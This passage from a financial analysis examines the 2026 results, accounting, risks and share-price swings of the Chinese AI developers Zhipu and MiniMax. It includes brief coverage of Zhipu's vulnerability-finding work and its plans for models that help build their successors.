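Heavy users may also matter more to Zhipu than they did. The ten customers that bring it the most revenue increased their daily use 98-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, more than twice the growth rate of the whole platform. Part of the gap exists because today's ten largest customers are bound to include those that grew fastest. But Zhipu's latest list of principal risks now includes changes among its customers, and the announcement doesn't give the share of revenue from the largest ones.

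Prices may be harder to raise now. In a Reuters report on the results, Mo and Baptista wrote that rivals including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices and rushing out new models. In August, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. The new model could still be profitable if it is cheap enough to run, but the half-year accounts end in June, too early to show whether it is.

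### Margins and the cost of computing

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4% in a year, even though the margin on paid access rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%. The overall margin fell because paid access, still the less profitable business, became much the larger one. If both businesses had kept their margins of early 2025, the shift toward paid access would have cut the overall margin to about 8%. The better margin on paid access raised it by nearly 22 percentage points, and a weaker margin on installations lowered it by about three.

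MiniMax reported that its margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and credited more efficient infrastructure. But subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full-year figures in the table gives a margin of about 34% for the second half, so the margin fell by almost half in the next six months. MiniMax does not discuss this drop. The drop coincided with rapid growth in the developer business, but the cause is uncertain because the accounts give no margin for each business.

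Neither interim announcement gives total spending on computing. The companies include the computing that serves customers in cost of sales, and the computing that trains new models in research spending. A rough estimate is possible because both companies disclose what they paid their staff.

Zhipu's research spending and cost of sales totalled RMB 2.83 billion in the first half of 2026. Its entire payroll, including share awards, was RMB 482 million, so even if every employee worked in research or on serving customers, at least RMB 2.35 billion went on things other than staff. The equivalent minimum for MiniMax is US$324 million. This non-staff spending was about 2.5 times revenue at Zhipu and 2.8 times at MiniMax. Not all of it is computing, but both companies name computing or cloud services as the main reason their costs rose.

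The amount Zhipu owed for computing services doubled in six months to RMB 1.43 billion, while its prepayments, mainly for computing, grew more than tenfold to RMB 1.24 billion. Zhipu said in its annual results that it had been short of computing capacity since February 2026, so it may have paid in advance to secure more. It has also tried to reduce the cost of producing each token, which it says has fallen 80% since the start of the year.

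### Why the net loss can mislead

Most of MiniMax's US$1.87 billion net loss in 2025 involved no spending at all.

Until MiniMax listed, its private investors held preferred shares and could, in certain circumstances, demand to be bought out. Accounting standards treat shares with that kind of right as debt. MiniMax recorded the debt at the shares' current value, so the recorded debt grew whenever the company became more valuable, and MiniMax reported each increase as a loss.

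Both companies also publish an adjusted loss, which leaves out this effect and some other items. For 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

| | MiniMax, US$ thousand | Zhipu, RMB thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 1,871,617 | 4,718,167 |
| Minus the increase in what it owed investors on their shares | 1,589,850 | 937,362 |
| Minus staff pay in the form of shares | 24,031 | 558,265 |
| Minus the costs of listing | 6,880 | 40,568 |
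| Adjusted loss | 250,856 | 3,181,972 |

The increase in the value of investors' shares accounts for 85% of MiniMax's net loss but only 20% of Zhipu's. Zhipu's investors had similar rights, but Zhipu recorded the present value of what it would have to pay to buy them out, which does not rise with the company's valuation. At about RMB 7.1 to the dollar, MiniMax's net loss was almost three times Zhipu's, but on the adjusted figures Zhipu lost nearly twice as much as MiniMax.

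MiniMax had a net loss of about US$1.36 billion in the last three months of 2025, just before its IPO, compared with US$512 million in the first nine months. At the end of December, its accounts valued the preferred shares at US$3.6 billion, or within HK$2 of the HK$165 offer price for each of the 171.4 million shares. In January, their value rose to almost exactly HK$165 each, adding a further loss of US$31 million, and they then became ordinary shares. If MiniMax had used the first day's closing price of HK$345 instead, it would have reported an additional loss of about US$4 billion.

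The same accounting explains why MiniMax had negative equity of US$2.65 billion at the end of 2025. Equity is what a company owns minus what it owes. MiniMax owned US$1.09 billion in assets, mostly cash and investments, and owed US$3.74 billion, of which US$3.60 billion was the preferred shares. Its other debts came to US$139 million, so without the preferred shares its equity would have been about US$950 million. The listing turned the preferred shares into equity, the IPO raised about US$700 million, and by June 2026 MiniMax had positive equity of US$1.35 billion.

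Zhipu went from negative equity of RMB 8.1 billion to positive equity of RMB 4.4 billion over the same six months. Even without the RMB 10.1 billion it owed investors on their shares, its equity at the end of 2025 would have been just under RMB 2 billion, which would cover less than eight months of adjusted losses at that year's rate. When Zhipu's directors approved the 2025 accounts, they had to explain why the company could keep operating for another year, and they cited the IPO money and RMB 5.2 billion of unused bank credit.

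In 2026 the distortion works the other way, and both companies appear to be moving towards profit, judging by net losses alone. MiniMax's net loss for the first half was 11% smaller than a year earlier and Zhipu's was 12% smaller, mainly because the charges for investors' shares stopped in January. Over the same period, MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled and Zhipu's grew by 12%.

The adjusted loss also has faults. It excludes share awards, which use no cash but dilute the other shareholders. Gains of RMB 195 million on Zhipu's stakes in other companies and on financial investments also reduced its adjusted loss for the first half of 2026, though they have little to do with selling models.

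The adjusted loss also doesn't measure how much cash a company uses. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax raised about US$700 million from its IPO and borrowed another US$98 million, but its cash rose by only US$273 million. It had spent roughly US$500 million, well above its adjusted loss of US$293 million. The largest reason for the difference was a US$249 million increase in prepayments and other receivables. MiniMax also added US$73 million of equipment. Such payments are recorded as expenses only later, as the company uses what it has paid for. Zhipu raised RMB 4.5 billion from its IPO in the same half-year, but its cash rose by only RMB 1.7 billion. Both companies sold more shares in July.

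### The US Entity List

Zhipu has been on the US Commerce Department's export blacklist, the Entity List, since January 2025. The list also names nine of its subsidiaries. Suppliers need a US licence to sell these companies goods, software or technology covered by American export rules.

Before its listing, Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on any of the restricted items between 2022 and June 2025. Its directors therefore expected no serious harm unless the US government widened the restrictions. But Zhipu gets most of its computing power from other companies and could suffer if they cannot buy enough chips. It lists this dependence among its principal risks.

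Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement* does not mention the list, although it refers readers to the prospectus for a fuller account of the risks. It does show that the company is adapting by running models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Zhipu considers their cost per token for programming work comparable to that of mainstream imported chips. It says their main weakness is limited memory, which makes very long inputs hard to handle. Zhipu does not identify the chips it uses to train new models, though a shortage of advanced chips would probably hurt it most in training.

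### The film studios' copyright suit

In August 2026, MiniMax disclosed that some of its subsidiaries were defending several intellectual-property cases, all unresolved at the end of June. It did not name the claimants, but the suit that Disney, Universal and other US entertainment companies filed before the listing fits the description. MiniMax has set aside no money for the cases because its directors could not predict whether the subsidiaries would win or what damages a court might award.

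A company normally records such a cost in advance only if it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. The cost of losing or settling the case could therefore appear in the accounts all at once. In the same announcement, MiniMax reports that it has no material contingent liabilities, meaning possible debts that depend on a future event. It is hard to see how the directors can be confident of that if they cannot estimate the damages.

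A court order limiting what Hailuo can generate could cost MiniMax more than damages would, by making the product less attractive. Hailuo supplied about a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax now depends less on its apps, but they still earned US$42.6 million in the first half of 2026.

### Safety and regulation

Zhipu discusses safety at some length in its interim announcement, and nearly all of the discussion concerns cybersecurity. By the end of June, Zhipu and outside security teams had used its models to find 2,436 software vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The oldest had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years. Zhipu reports each vulnerability to Chinese national databases and publishes the details only after the software's maker has fixed it.

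A model that can find such flaws can also help an attacker, so Zhipu restricts its most sensitive cybersecurity functions to researchers and institutions whose identity it has verified. It can't restrict who uses its open-weight models in this way, so the important safeguard for them is testing and adjusting them before release. Zhipu has outside teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities at that stage, but it doesn't name the teams, publish their findings in the announcement or say what result would lead it to withhold the weights.

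Zhipu also intends its models to do more of the work of building their successors. An agent based on GLM-5.3 helped its engineers triple the speed of the system that runs its models on Chinese chips, and earlier models now build some of the training exercises for later ones. Zhipu calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make better versions of itself. Many engineers are still involved, and Zhipu promises that people will keep judging the risks, with help from outside evaluators.

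Zhipu's list of principal risks covers competition, staff, computing supplies, patents and increasingly strict Chinese regulation of AI, but not harm that its models might cause. MiniMax's interim announcement does not discuss model safety or AI regulation.

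## The rise in share prices and Zhipu's HK$31 billion share sale, January to July 2026

Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax both rose to many times their offer prices, but they peaked three months apart. MiniMax reached about HK$1,330 during trading on 18 March, eight times its offer price, and had fallen by more than three-quarters by 9 July. Zhipu peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June, almost 26 times its offer price. Its shares were still at HK$1,825 on 8 July, and the next morning the company arranged to sell new shares for HK$31.4 billion, more than six times what its IPO had raised.

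| Date | Company | Closing price | Multiple of offer price | Reported around that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Zhipu | HK$131.50 | 1.1 | First day of trading |
| 9 January | MiniMax | HK$345 | 2.1 | First day of trading |
| 20 January | Zhipu | HK$207.40 | 1.8 | |
| 5 February | MiniMax | HK$486 | 2.9 | |
| 12 February | Zhipu | HK$402 | 3.5 | GLM-5 model, higher subscription prices |
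| 3 March | MiniMax | HK$821 | 5.0 | 2025 results |
| 10 March | MiniMax | HK$1,220 | 7.4 | Popularity of the OpenClaw agent |
| 12 March | Zhipu | HK$555.50 | 4.8 | |
| 18 March | MiniMax | HK$1,238 | 7.5 | Record high during the day |
| 28 April | Zhipu | HK$800 | 6.9 | |
| 29 May | MiniMax | HK$840 | 5.1 | |
| 12 June | Zhipu | HK$1,097 | 9.4 | Lock-ups about to end |
| 12 June | MiniMax | HK$396 | 2.4 | Lock-ups about to end |
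| 22 June | Zhipu | HK$2,410 | 20.7 | GLM-5.2 model, record high during the day |
| 8 July | Zhipu | HK$1,825 | 15.7 | Cornerstone lock-up ends |
| 9 July | MiniMax | HK$297.40 | 1.8 | Lock-ups end |

Zhipu's closing share prices for 20 January and 28 April come from Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026), and its closing price for 12 March comes from Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*. MiniMax's closing price for 5 February comes from Google Finance's *MiniMax Group Inc*.

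### New models in February and MiniMax's peak in March

Chinese developers hurried to release models before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, when they compete for new users. Zhipu's GLM-5, designed mainly for programming and for agents that carry out tasks on their own, helped lift the company's shares by 29% on 12 February, according to *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026). *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reported that Zhipu also raised the price of new subscriptions to its coding plan by at least 30% that day. Because the two events coincided, the day's share price can't show which had the larger effect.

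In the week to 13 February, Zhipu's shares rose about 120% and MiniMax's about 40%, while the Hang Seng Tech Index of large technology companies in Hong Kong barely moved, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). MiniMax released its own new model, M2.5, that week. Ke Yan, an analyst quoted by China Daily (2026), thought it came very close to Anthropic's best model on several benchmarks.

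Zhipu's shares rose 42.7% on 20 February, when the market reopened after the Lunar New Year holiday, and fell 22.8% on the next trading day, according to PortfoliosLab. These were the stock's largest one-day gain and loss in the first half of 2026. Over the two days, the shares gained about 10%.

MiniMax's shares rose 9% on 3 March after it reported that its revenue had more than doubled in 2025 (Liu, *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*, 2026). They gained another 24% on 9 March and 22% on 10 March. The main reason given was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become very popular with developers. Such agents use up tokens quickly because they call a language model repeatedly as they work, and MiniMax was one of the models that OpenClaw officially supported. MiniMax's annual recurring revenue had risen by half in two months, to US$150 million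 (CnTechPost, *MiniMax shares surge in Hong Kong as OpenClaw boom drives token usage*, 2026). Jiang, in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*, also linked the 10 March gain to OpenClaw.

On 11 March MiniMax had a market value of HK$352 billion, more than the HK$338 billion of the long-established search company Baidu, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Market Value Tops Baidu’s After Chinese AI Startup’s Stock Surge*. A week later ET Net (2026) reported a new high of HK$1,328 for MiniMax's share price, and Futu puts the peak at HK$1,330.

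### Zhipu's rise from April and the falls in June

Zhipu's shares rose 30% on 1 April, after it published its 2025 results, and passed HK$1,000 for the first time on 13 April, according to Futu. The company raised its AI model prices again that spring, charging roughly 8% to 17% more for GLM-5.1 than for older models. The shares rose 16.2% on the news, according to Investing.com's *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year*. They had fallen back to HK$800 by late April, but reached HK$1,993 during trading at the end of May. That briefly took Zhipu's market capitalisation above HK$880 billion, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026).

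MiniMax had more trouble changing its prices. On 1 June it began charging per token instead of per request. Customers complained that it had given no warning and that they were using up their monthly allowances far too quickly. MiniMax apologised the same evening and let existing users keep their plans without weekly limits, GMT8 Press reported.

Both shares fell sharply that week. On the morning of 5 June, MiniMax was more than 50% below its peak and Zhipu was 34% below, according to 凤凰网's *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元* (2026). MiniMax's decline had begun in March and had already exceeded a third before June, while Zhipu's took about a week. By early afternoon, MiniMax was down more than 13% for the day and Zhipu more than 9%, according to 证券时报's *港股大模型概念股持续下挫 MINIMAX-W跌逾13%*.

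The falls continued until 12 June. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) linked them to the July lock-up dates, although investors had known those dates since January. The Hang Seng Tech Index had also fallen 8.4% in a month, and SPDB International, a brokerage, thought money was moving towards very large new listings. SpaceX went public on 12 June. Zhipu and MiniMax had both recently disclosed plans for second listings in Shanghai, so investors could expect more new shares.

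Zhipu's shares recovered within days. Its new model, GLM-5.2, came second in a global ranking of models for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chang and Feng, in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*, report that JPMorgan then raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16%, and that the shares closed up 15.1% on 22 June. The previous close was therefore about HK$2,094, nearly double the price on 12 June.

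Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) gives the day's peak as HK$2,980 and the close as HK$2,410. Zhipu had about 446 million shares in issue, so its market value fell by about HK$254 billion between the peak and the close, roughly five times the company's total value at its offer price. By 7 July the shares had fallen to HK$1,610.

### Index entry and Stock Connect

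Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June. They replaced two software companies, Kingdee and Kingsoft, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*. Morgan Stanley calculated that the index would have returned about 5 percentage points more for the year if it had included both companies from their IPOs, Wu reported in *Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone*. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares that enter it, and they normally do so just before the change takes effect, in this case around Friday 5 June. Both shares were falling sharply then, so the funds' buying was evidently too small to outweigh the selling.

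The Stock Connect programme links the Hong Kong exchange with those in Shanghai and Shenzhen. China restricts how much money its residents can move abroad, but through Stock Connect they can buy approved Hong Kong shares from a mainland brokerage account and pay in renminbi. On 4 June mainland investors held 19.64% of the total share capital of the approved companies, according to 证券时报, so admission gives a company access to a very large group of buyers.

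The Shanghai exchange added Zhipu to its Stock Connect list effective 8 June, GMT8 Press' *Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) reported. MiniMax joined only on 6 August, probably because companies with weighted voting rights must wait more than six months after listing. MiniMax's shares rose as much as 22.8% that day, to HK$311.60, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026).

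### Why the prices rose

Many analysts attributed the rise to scarcity, since investors who wanted to own a language-model developer without also owning a large internet company's shopping or advertising business had very few shares to choose from. FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* quotes Xiong Wei of UBS making this argument. Dolphin Research justified a premium for Zhipu partly by arguing that the United States had two champions, OpenAI and Anthropic, while China had only one. The February prices fit this explanation, because both shares rose sharply while the wider technology index was flat. Cha's *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech* likewise describes investors moving from the large technology companies into specialist developers.

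But MiniMax was just as scarce in June as in March, and its share price had fallen by two-thirds. Scarcity may explain why investors would pay a lot for either company, but not why they came to prefer Zhipu so strongly.

The small free float made both the rises and the falls larger. Before July, at most about 17.4 million Zhipu shares could trade. In late April an average of about 2 million shares changed hands each day, according to Stock Analysis, so the number traded equaled the entire float about every nine trading days. With so few shares available, a modest number of investors changing their minds could produce swings like those of 20 and 23 February.

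The end of the lock-ups partly tested this explanation. The number of Zhipu shares that could trade more than doubled on 8 July, and the price rose 13%. But most cornerstone investors had pledged to keep their shares, so the supply for sale may hardly have changed, and the rise doesn't show that the float was unimportant. MiniMax's shares fell 18% on 9 July even though several of its investors had made similar pledges.

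MiniMax also had more potential sellers. Between 12 and 18 March, the P that marks a pre-commercial company disappeared from MiniMax's short name in ET Net (2026) headlines, which suggests that the exchange had lifted the designation. That would have ended the lock-up on its earlier investors sooner, in July. Liu (2026) confirms in *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* that pre-IPO and cornerstone investors became free to sell on 9 July.

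Revenue growth is the best-documented reason for optimism. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times. Investors didn't see those accounts until August, but they could see Zhipu raise its prices twice and keep attracting customers. Both companies' shares also rose on their 2025 results. The two share prices moved apart probably partly because of Zhipu's success in charging more and MiniMax's apology in June.

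Even so, the share prices were very high relative to revenue. FT中文网 calculated that investors were paying more than 1,000 times Zhipu's 2025 sales at the late-May peak. JPMorgan expected revenue to grow more than sixfold in 2026, to about RMB 4.6 billion, and Zhipu's market capitalisation on 22 June was roughly 200 times that forecast. To meet the forecast, Zhipu would need about RMB 3.6 billion of revenue in the second half of the year, nearly four times as much as in the first. The bank expected Zhipu to make a profit in 2028. It raised its revenue forecasts by 7% to 16%, which looks small next to a share price that doubled in less than two weeks.

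Dolphin Research made a similar comparison using recurring revenue. If Zhipu's recurring revenue reached US$1.73 billion by the end of 2026, which Dolphin considered optimistic, the company would be valued at about 80 times that figure, nearly twice Anthropic's multiple when Anthropic was a similar size.

Mainland demand through Stock Connect came too late to explain most of the rise. Zhipu's shares had already reached 17 times their offer price before mainland investors could buy them this way, though other investors may have bought earlier, hoping to sell to mainland buyers. The shares rose more than 8% during trading on 8 June, their first day in the programme, and fell more than 8% on the morning of 10 June, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股AI概念股震荡走低，智谱跌超8%* (2026). Mainland buyers may have contributed to the surge later that month, but the surge also coincided with GLM-5.2 and the JPMorgan note.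 MiniMax's jump on 6 August is better evidence that admission to Stock Connect can itself move a share price.

### Zhipu's share sale

Hong Kong's listing rules generally stop a company from issuing more shares for six months after it lists. Zhipu sold new shares almost as soon as that period ended. On the evening of 8 July its bank, CICC, offered investors 19.78 million shares at between HK$1,588 and HK$1,698, according to a term sheet that Reuters saw and The Standard reported. Zhipu agreed to sell at HK$1,588, the bottom of the range, before trading opened on 9 July.

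That price was 12.99% below the previous close of HK$1,825 and 6.72% below the average close of the previous five trading days, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). The 12.99% discount looks steep because the shares had jumped 13% the day before the sale. Buyers paid only about 1.4% less than the 7 July close, before the jump.

The proceeds show how much a high share price is worth to a company that needs money:

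- At HK$1,588 each, 19.78 million shares raised HK$31.41 billion.
- At the IPO price of HK$116.20, the same shares would have raised HK$2.3 billion.
- To raise HK$31.41 billion at the IPO price, Zhipu would have had to issue about 270 million shares. Existing holders would then have owned only 62% of the company.

The new shares Zhipu sold made up 4.25% of the company after the sale, so a shareholder who had owned 1% of Zhipu now owned about 0.96%. The founders' group's stake fell from 29.84% to 28.58%.

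The sale diluted existing shareholders' ownership by 4.25%, but they lost much less in value because Zhipu received cash for the new shares. If the shares were worth HK$1,825 each before the sale, the company was worth about HK$814 billion, and the buyers added HK$31 billion. Dividing the total by the enlarged number of shares gives about HK$1,815 a share, a loss of roughly 0.6% for existing shareholders. They lost this because the new shares were sold at a discount, for HK$1,588. If the shares were worth less than HK$1,825, the loss was smaller, and if they were worth less than HK$1,588, existing shareholders gained.

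Zhipu sold the shares without a separate shareholder vote. At the annual meeting on 22 June, the day the share price peaked, shareholders had authorised the directors to issue up to 89.2 million shares, and the sale used less than a quarter of that number.

By 30 June, less than six months after its IPO, Zhipu had spent HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion in net proceeds, including all HK$3.43 billion set aside for research. It still had about RMB 4 billion in cash, so it was not about to run out. Zhipu gave growing demand and research costs as reasons for the share sale, and also mentioned "capturing favourable market windows".

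The sale closed on 13 July with every share sold, and Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) divides the net proceeds into three parts:

- Research gets 55%, or about HK$17.3 billion, including the cost of computing.
- Business expansion, investments and acquisitions get 15%, or HK$4.7 billion.
- Working capital, debt repayment and general purposes get 30%, or HK$9.4 billion.

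HK$17.3 billion would last about three and a half years at the rate Zhipu spent on research in the first half of 2026. Zhipu expects to use the money by the end of 2027, so it plans to spend more than twice as fast.

Part of the research money is for models that write their own code, produce their own training data and train other models. Zhipu also plans to hire more AI safety specialists and to study how models reach their decisions internally, but it gives no separate budget for safety.

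The sale was oversubscribed, and the 20 largest buyers took about 80% of the shares, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* (2026). They included sovereign wealth funds and existing shareholders. Large American institutions could take part, although Zhipu had excluded all US persons from its IPO. The US investment rule largely exempts shares that already trade on an exchange, which probably explains the change.

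Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised CICC on the sale, calls it the world's first follow-on share sale by an independent developer of language models and the largest by a Chapter 18C company. The sale increased the number of tradable shares from about 43 million to 63 million.

### MiniMax's share and bond sale

MiniMax announced its own sale on 10 July, the day after its shares fell 18%. It sold shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a fixed price. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* confirms that the company completed both parts.

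| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Sale completed | 13 July | 14 July (shares), 16 July (bonds) |
| New shares | 19.78 million | 35.6 million |
| Price per share | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Discount to the last close | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Money raised from shares | HK$31.41 billion | HK$9.54 billion |
| New shares as part of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| Money raised from convertible bonds | None | HK$6.5 billion |

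MiniMax sold a stake more than twice as large as the one Zhipu sold, but raised less than a third as much from the shares. At its closing price on 18 March, MiniMax could have raised the same HK$9.54 billion by selling about 7.7 million shares, but it had then been listed for less than six months.

Liu reported that more than 20 sovereign wealth funds and long-term investors increased their stakes through the deal, as did several investors from before the IPO. MiniMax plans to spend 80% of the money on computing infrastructure and research. Yan Junjie, the founder, gave up all pay until the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Yan's stake fell from 25.2% to 22.7% of the shares. But 74.1 million of Yan's shares carry ten votes each and the other 5 million carry one, so Yan still has about 69% of the votes.

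The bonds pay no interest and fall due in 2027. Holders can convert them into shares at HK$335 each, 12.6% above the closing price on 9 July. If they all convert, MiniMax will issue another 19.4 million shares. Together with the 35.6 million already sold, that would use most of the roughly 62 million shares it could issue without a further vote. If the shares stay below HK$335, holders have little reason to convert, and MiniMax will have to repay the HK$6.5 billion in cash.

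## The fall in share prices, July to December 2026

Zhipu's shares fell about 81% in five months, from HK$1,825 at the close on 8 July to roughly HK$340 on 7 December. MiniMax's fell about 41%, from HK$297.40 on 9 July to roughly HK$174, but by 9 July they had already lost three-quarters of their value since March. By 7 December, both companies' shares had fallen about 86% from their closing prices on the days they peaked.

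MiniMax's shares fell below their IPO price for a time. They closed at around HK$111 on 2 December, a third below that price, and then rose by more than half in three trading days after the company released a new model.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate closing price, 7 December | HK$340 | HK$174 |
| Market capitalisation | HK$158 billion | HK$61 billion |
| Change from the IPO price | Up about 190% | Up about 5% |
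| Change from the price in the July share sale | Down 79% | Down 35% |
| Change from the close on the day of the peak | Down 86% | Down 86% |

These closing prices are estimates, accurate to within about HK$10 for Zhipu and HK$1 for MiniMax. 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026) put MiniMax at HK$169 on the morning of 7 December, up 8.75%, which implies a previous close of about HK$155.40. 每日经济新闻 reported that MiniMax closed up nearly 12% that day. Zhipu traded at about HK$400 on the morning of 4 December, up about 14%, according to now.com財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). Zhipu closed up just over 2% that day, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026), and fell a little over 5% on 7 December.

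### Was there a share split?

A company can split each share into several or give shareholders free extra shares (a bonus issue). Either lowers the share price without making anyone poorer, so a fall of 81% needs checking against any change in the number of shares.

Zhipu's share count had not changed in that way by 9 October. Google Finance then showed 241.09 million listed shares, which matches the total of the shares sold in the IPO, the older shares converted for trading and the shares sold in July. It also listed the lowest price of the past year as HK$116.10, the same price that CICC paid in January. A data provider would normally restate that price after a split. HKEX's one relevant notice from July changed only Zhipu's English name.

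Zhipu's later fall, from just under HK$500 on 20 October to about HK$340, is smaller than the 50% drop that even a two-for-one split would cause, and market reports record several days of heavy losses in between. MiniMax's share count had barely changed by December. 伊 (2026), in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*, gave a market value of HK$61.755 billion at HK$175.20 a share, which implies about 352 million shares, only 1% more than after the July share sale. The losses are therefore real, and the prices need no adjustment for share splits.

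### The course of the fall

About four-fifths of the fall in Zhipu's share price, measured in Hong Kong dollars, came before 9 October, when the shares closed at HK$641.50. They dropped below HK$500 on 20 October, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026).

The table lists some of the largest daily moves. Most percentages are rounded down, and those recorded during trading may differ from the change at the close.

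| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | Measured | Other shares that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | +13% | – | Close | Hang Seng Index +3%, Alibaba +12% |
| 9 July | – | −18% | Close | |
| 14 July | −9% | – | During trading | |
| 15 July | +8% | +13% | During trading | |
| 17 July | −16% | – | During trading | |
| 21 July | +30% | – | During trading | |
| 21 August | +11% | +14% | During trading | |
| 31 August | – | +16% | Close | Hang Seng Index −0.1% |
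| 11 September | Fell | −7% | Close | Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi rose |
| 15 October | −10% | −10% | During trading | |
| 20 October | −6% | −7% | During trading | |
| 16 November | −11% | −15% | During trading | |
| 23 November | −7% | −7% | Opening | GigaDevice −5%, Biren −4% |
| 25 November | −10% | −8% | During trading | |
| 3 December | +3% | +19% | Close | Hang Seng Tech Index −0.6% |
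| 4 December | +2% | +17% | Close | Hang Seng Tech Index −1.4% |
| 7 December | −5% | +12% | Close | Hang Seng Tech Index +1.0% |

The decline was uneven. On the morning of 2 December, Zhipu's shares rose more than 4% and then fell more than 10%, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026).

From September to late November, the two companies' shares usually fell on the same days, so a problem at only one company, such as weak results, can't explain much of the fall in that period.

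### The end of the July lock-ups

Just before the cornerstone investors' lock-ups ended on 8 and 9 July, analysts quoted by The Standard expected selling pressure on both shares and thought investors might move back into older technology companies.

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July, a very good day for the whole market. Caixin read the rise as a sign of investors' confidence, but the cornerstone investors' pledges to keep their shares may have had little to do with it. Alibaba, which had no lock-up ending, rose almost as much.

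MiniMax's 18% fall on 9 July fits the lock-up explanation better, since far more of its shares became tradable than Zhipu's. CICC estimated that about 63% of MiniMax's shares in Hong Kong would become tradable in July, GMT8 Press reported. For Zhipu, the figure was under 6% of the company.

Over the following five months, though, Zhipu fell by twice the percentage that MiniMax did, the opposite of what one would expect from the number of freed shares. MiniMax's price had already fallen a long way by July, perhaps because investors sold early, which may partly explain the difference.

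Trading volumes are also evidence against a lasting effect from any selling by the cornerstone investors. An average of 6.34 million Zhipu shares changed hands each day, according to Google Finance figures from October. The cornerstone investors held 25.68 million, about four days' trading. If they all broke their pledges in July, their selling could have pushed the price down for weeks but would hardly explain the falls in October and November.

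Zhipu's shares were still heavily traded after the float grew. In April, about 11% of its tradable shares changed hands each day, and in October the daily average was still about 10% of a much larger float. The share price also moved by 10% or more on several days that autumn, so a small float can't have been the only reason for its earlier swings.

A much bigger release is due in January 2027, when earlier shareholders become free to sell up to 40% of Zhipu, as TMTPost reported in *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*. These 178.3 million shares are nearly three times the current float and were worth about HK$61 billion at the 7 December price. Investors who expect heavy selling in January have a reason to sell first, and both companies' shares fell sharply in the weeks before the July release. Such early selling could explain some of Zhipu's fall in the autumn,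 but it is a much weaker explanation for MiniMax, whose outside investors could already sell and whose shares fell just as hard on most of the same days.

### The July share sales

Zhipu and MiniMax both sold new shares within days of the lock-ups ending. Zhipu's sale closed on 13 July, and its shares fell more than 9% at one point the next day, according to 每日经济新闻. Some buyers may have sold immediately. Zhipu's shares were up about 8% on 15 July.

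Dilution explains almost none of the fall, since Zhipu's share sale cost existing shareholders at most about 0.6% of their shares' value. The 19.78 million new shares equalled only about three days' trading at the average volume shown in October.

The buyers in the July sale paid HK$31.4 billion for shares that were worth about HK$6.7 billion on 7 December. Zhipu kept the money, which equals a fifth of its December market value, so the sale looks much better for the older shareholders than it did in July. To raise the same amount at HK$340 a share, Zhipu would have had to issue about 92 million shares, more than the 89.2 million its directors had authority to issue.

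Unlike Zhipu, which sold only shares, MiniMax also sold convertible bonds. By December, its share price would have had to nearly double for the bonds to be worth converting. If the price doesn't recover enough before the bonds fall due in 2027, MiniMax will have to repay them in cash, an amount equal to about a tenth of its current market value.

### Kimi K3 and price competition

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July. A strong open-weight model from a rival could plausibly hurt both listed companies, because customers can switch to it and other firms can offer it. Zhipu's shares were down more than 16% during trading on 17 July. Two trading days later, they were up almost 30%, according to 每日经济新闻.

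If K3 caused the first move, investors changed their minds quickly. K3 was also released within days of the share sale, so their effects on July share prices can't be separated. K3 may have hurt the companies more slowly by taking customers or forcing them to cut prices, but that would appear in their sales and margins, and the accounts for the second half of 2026 are not yet out.

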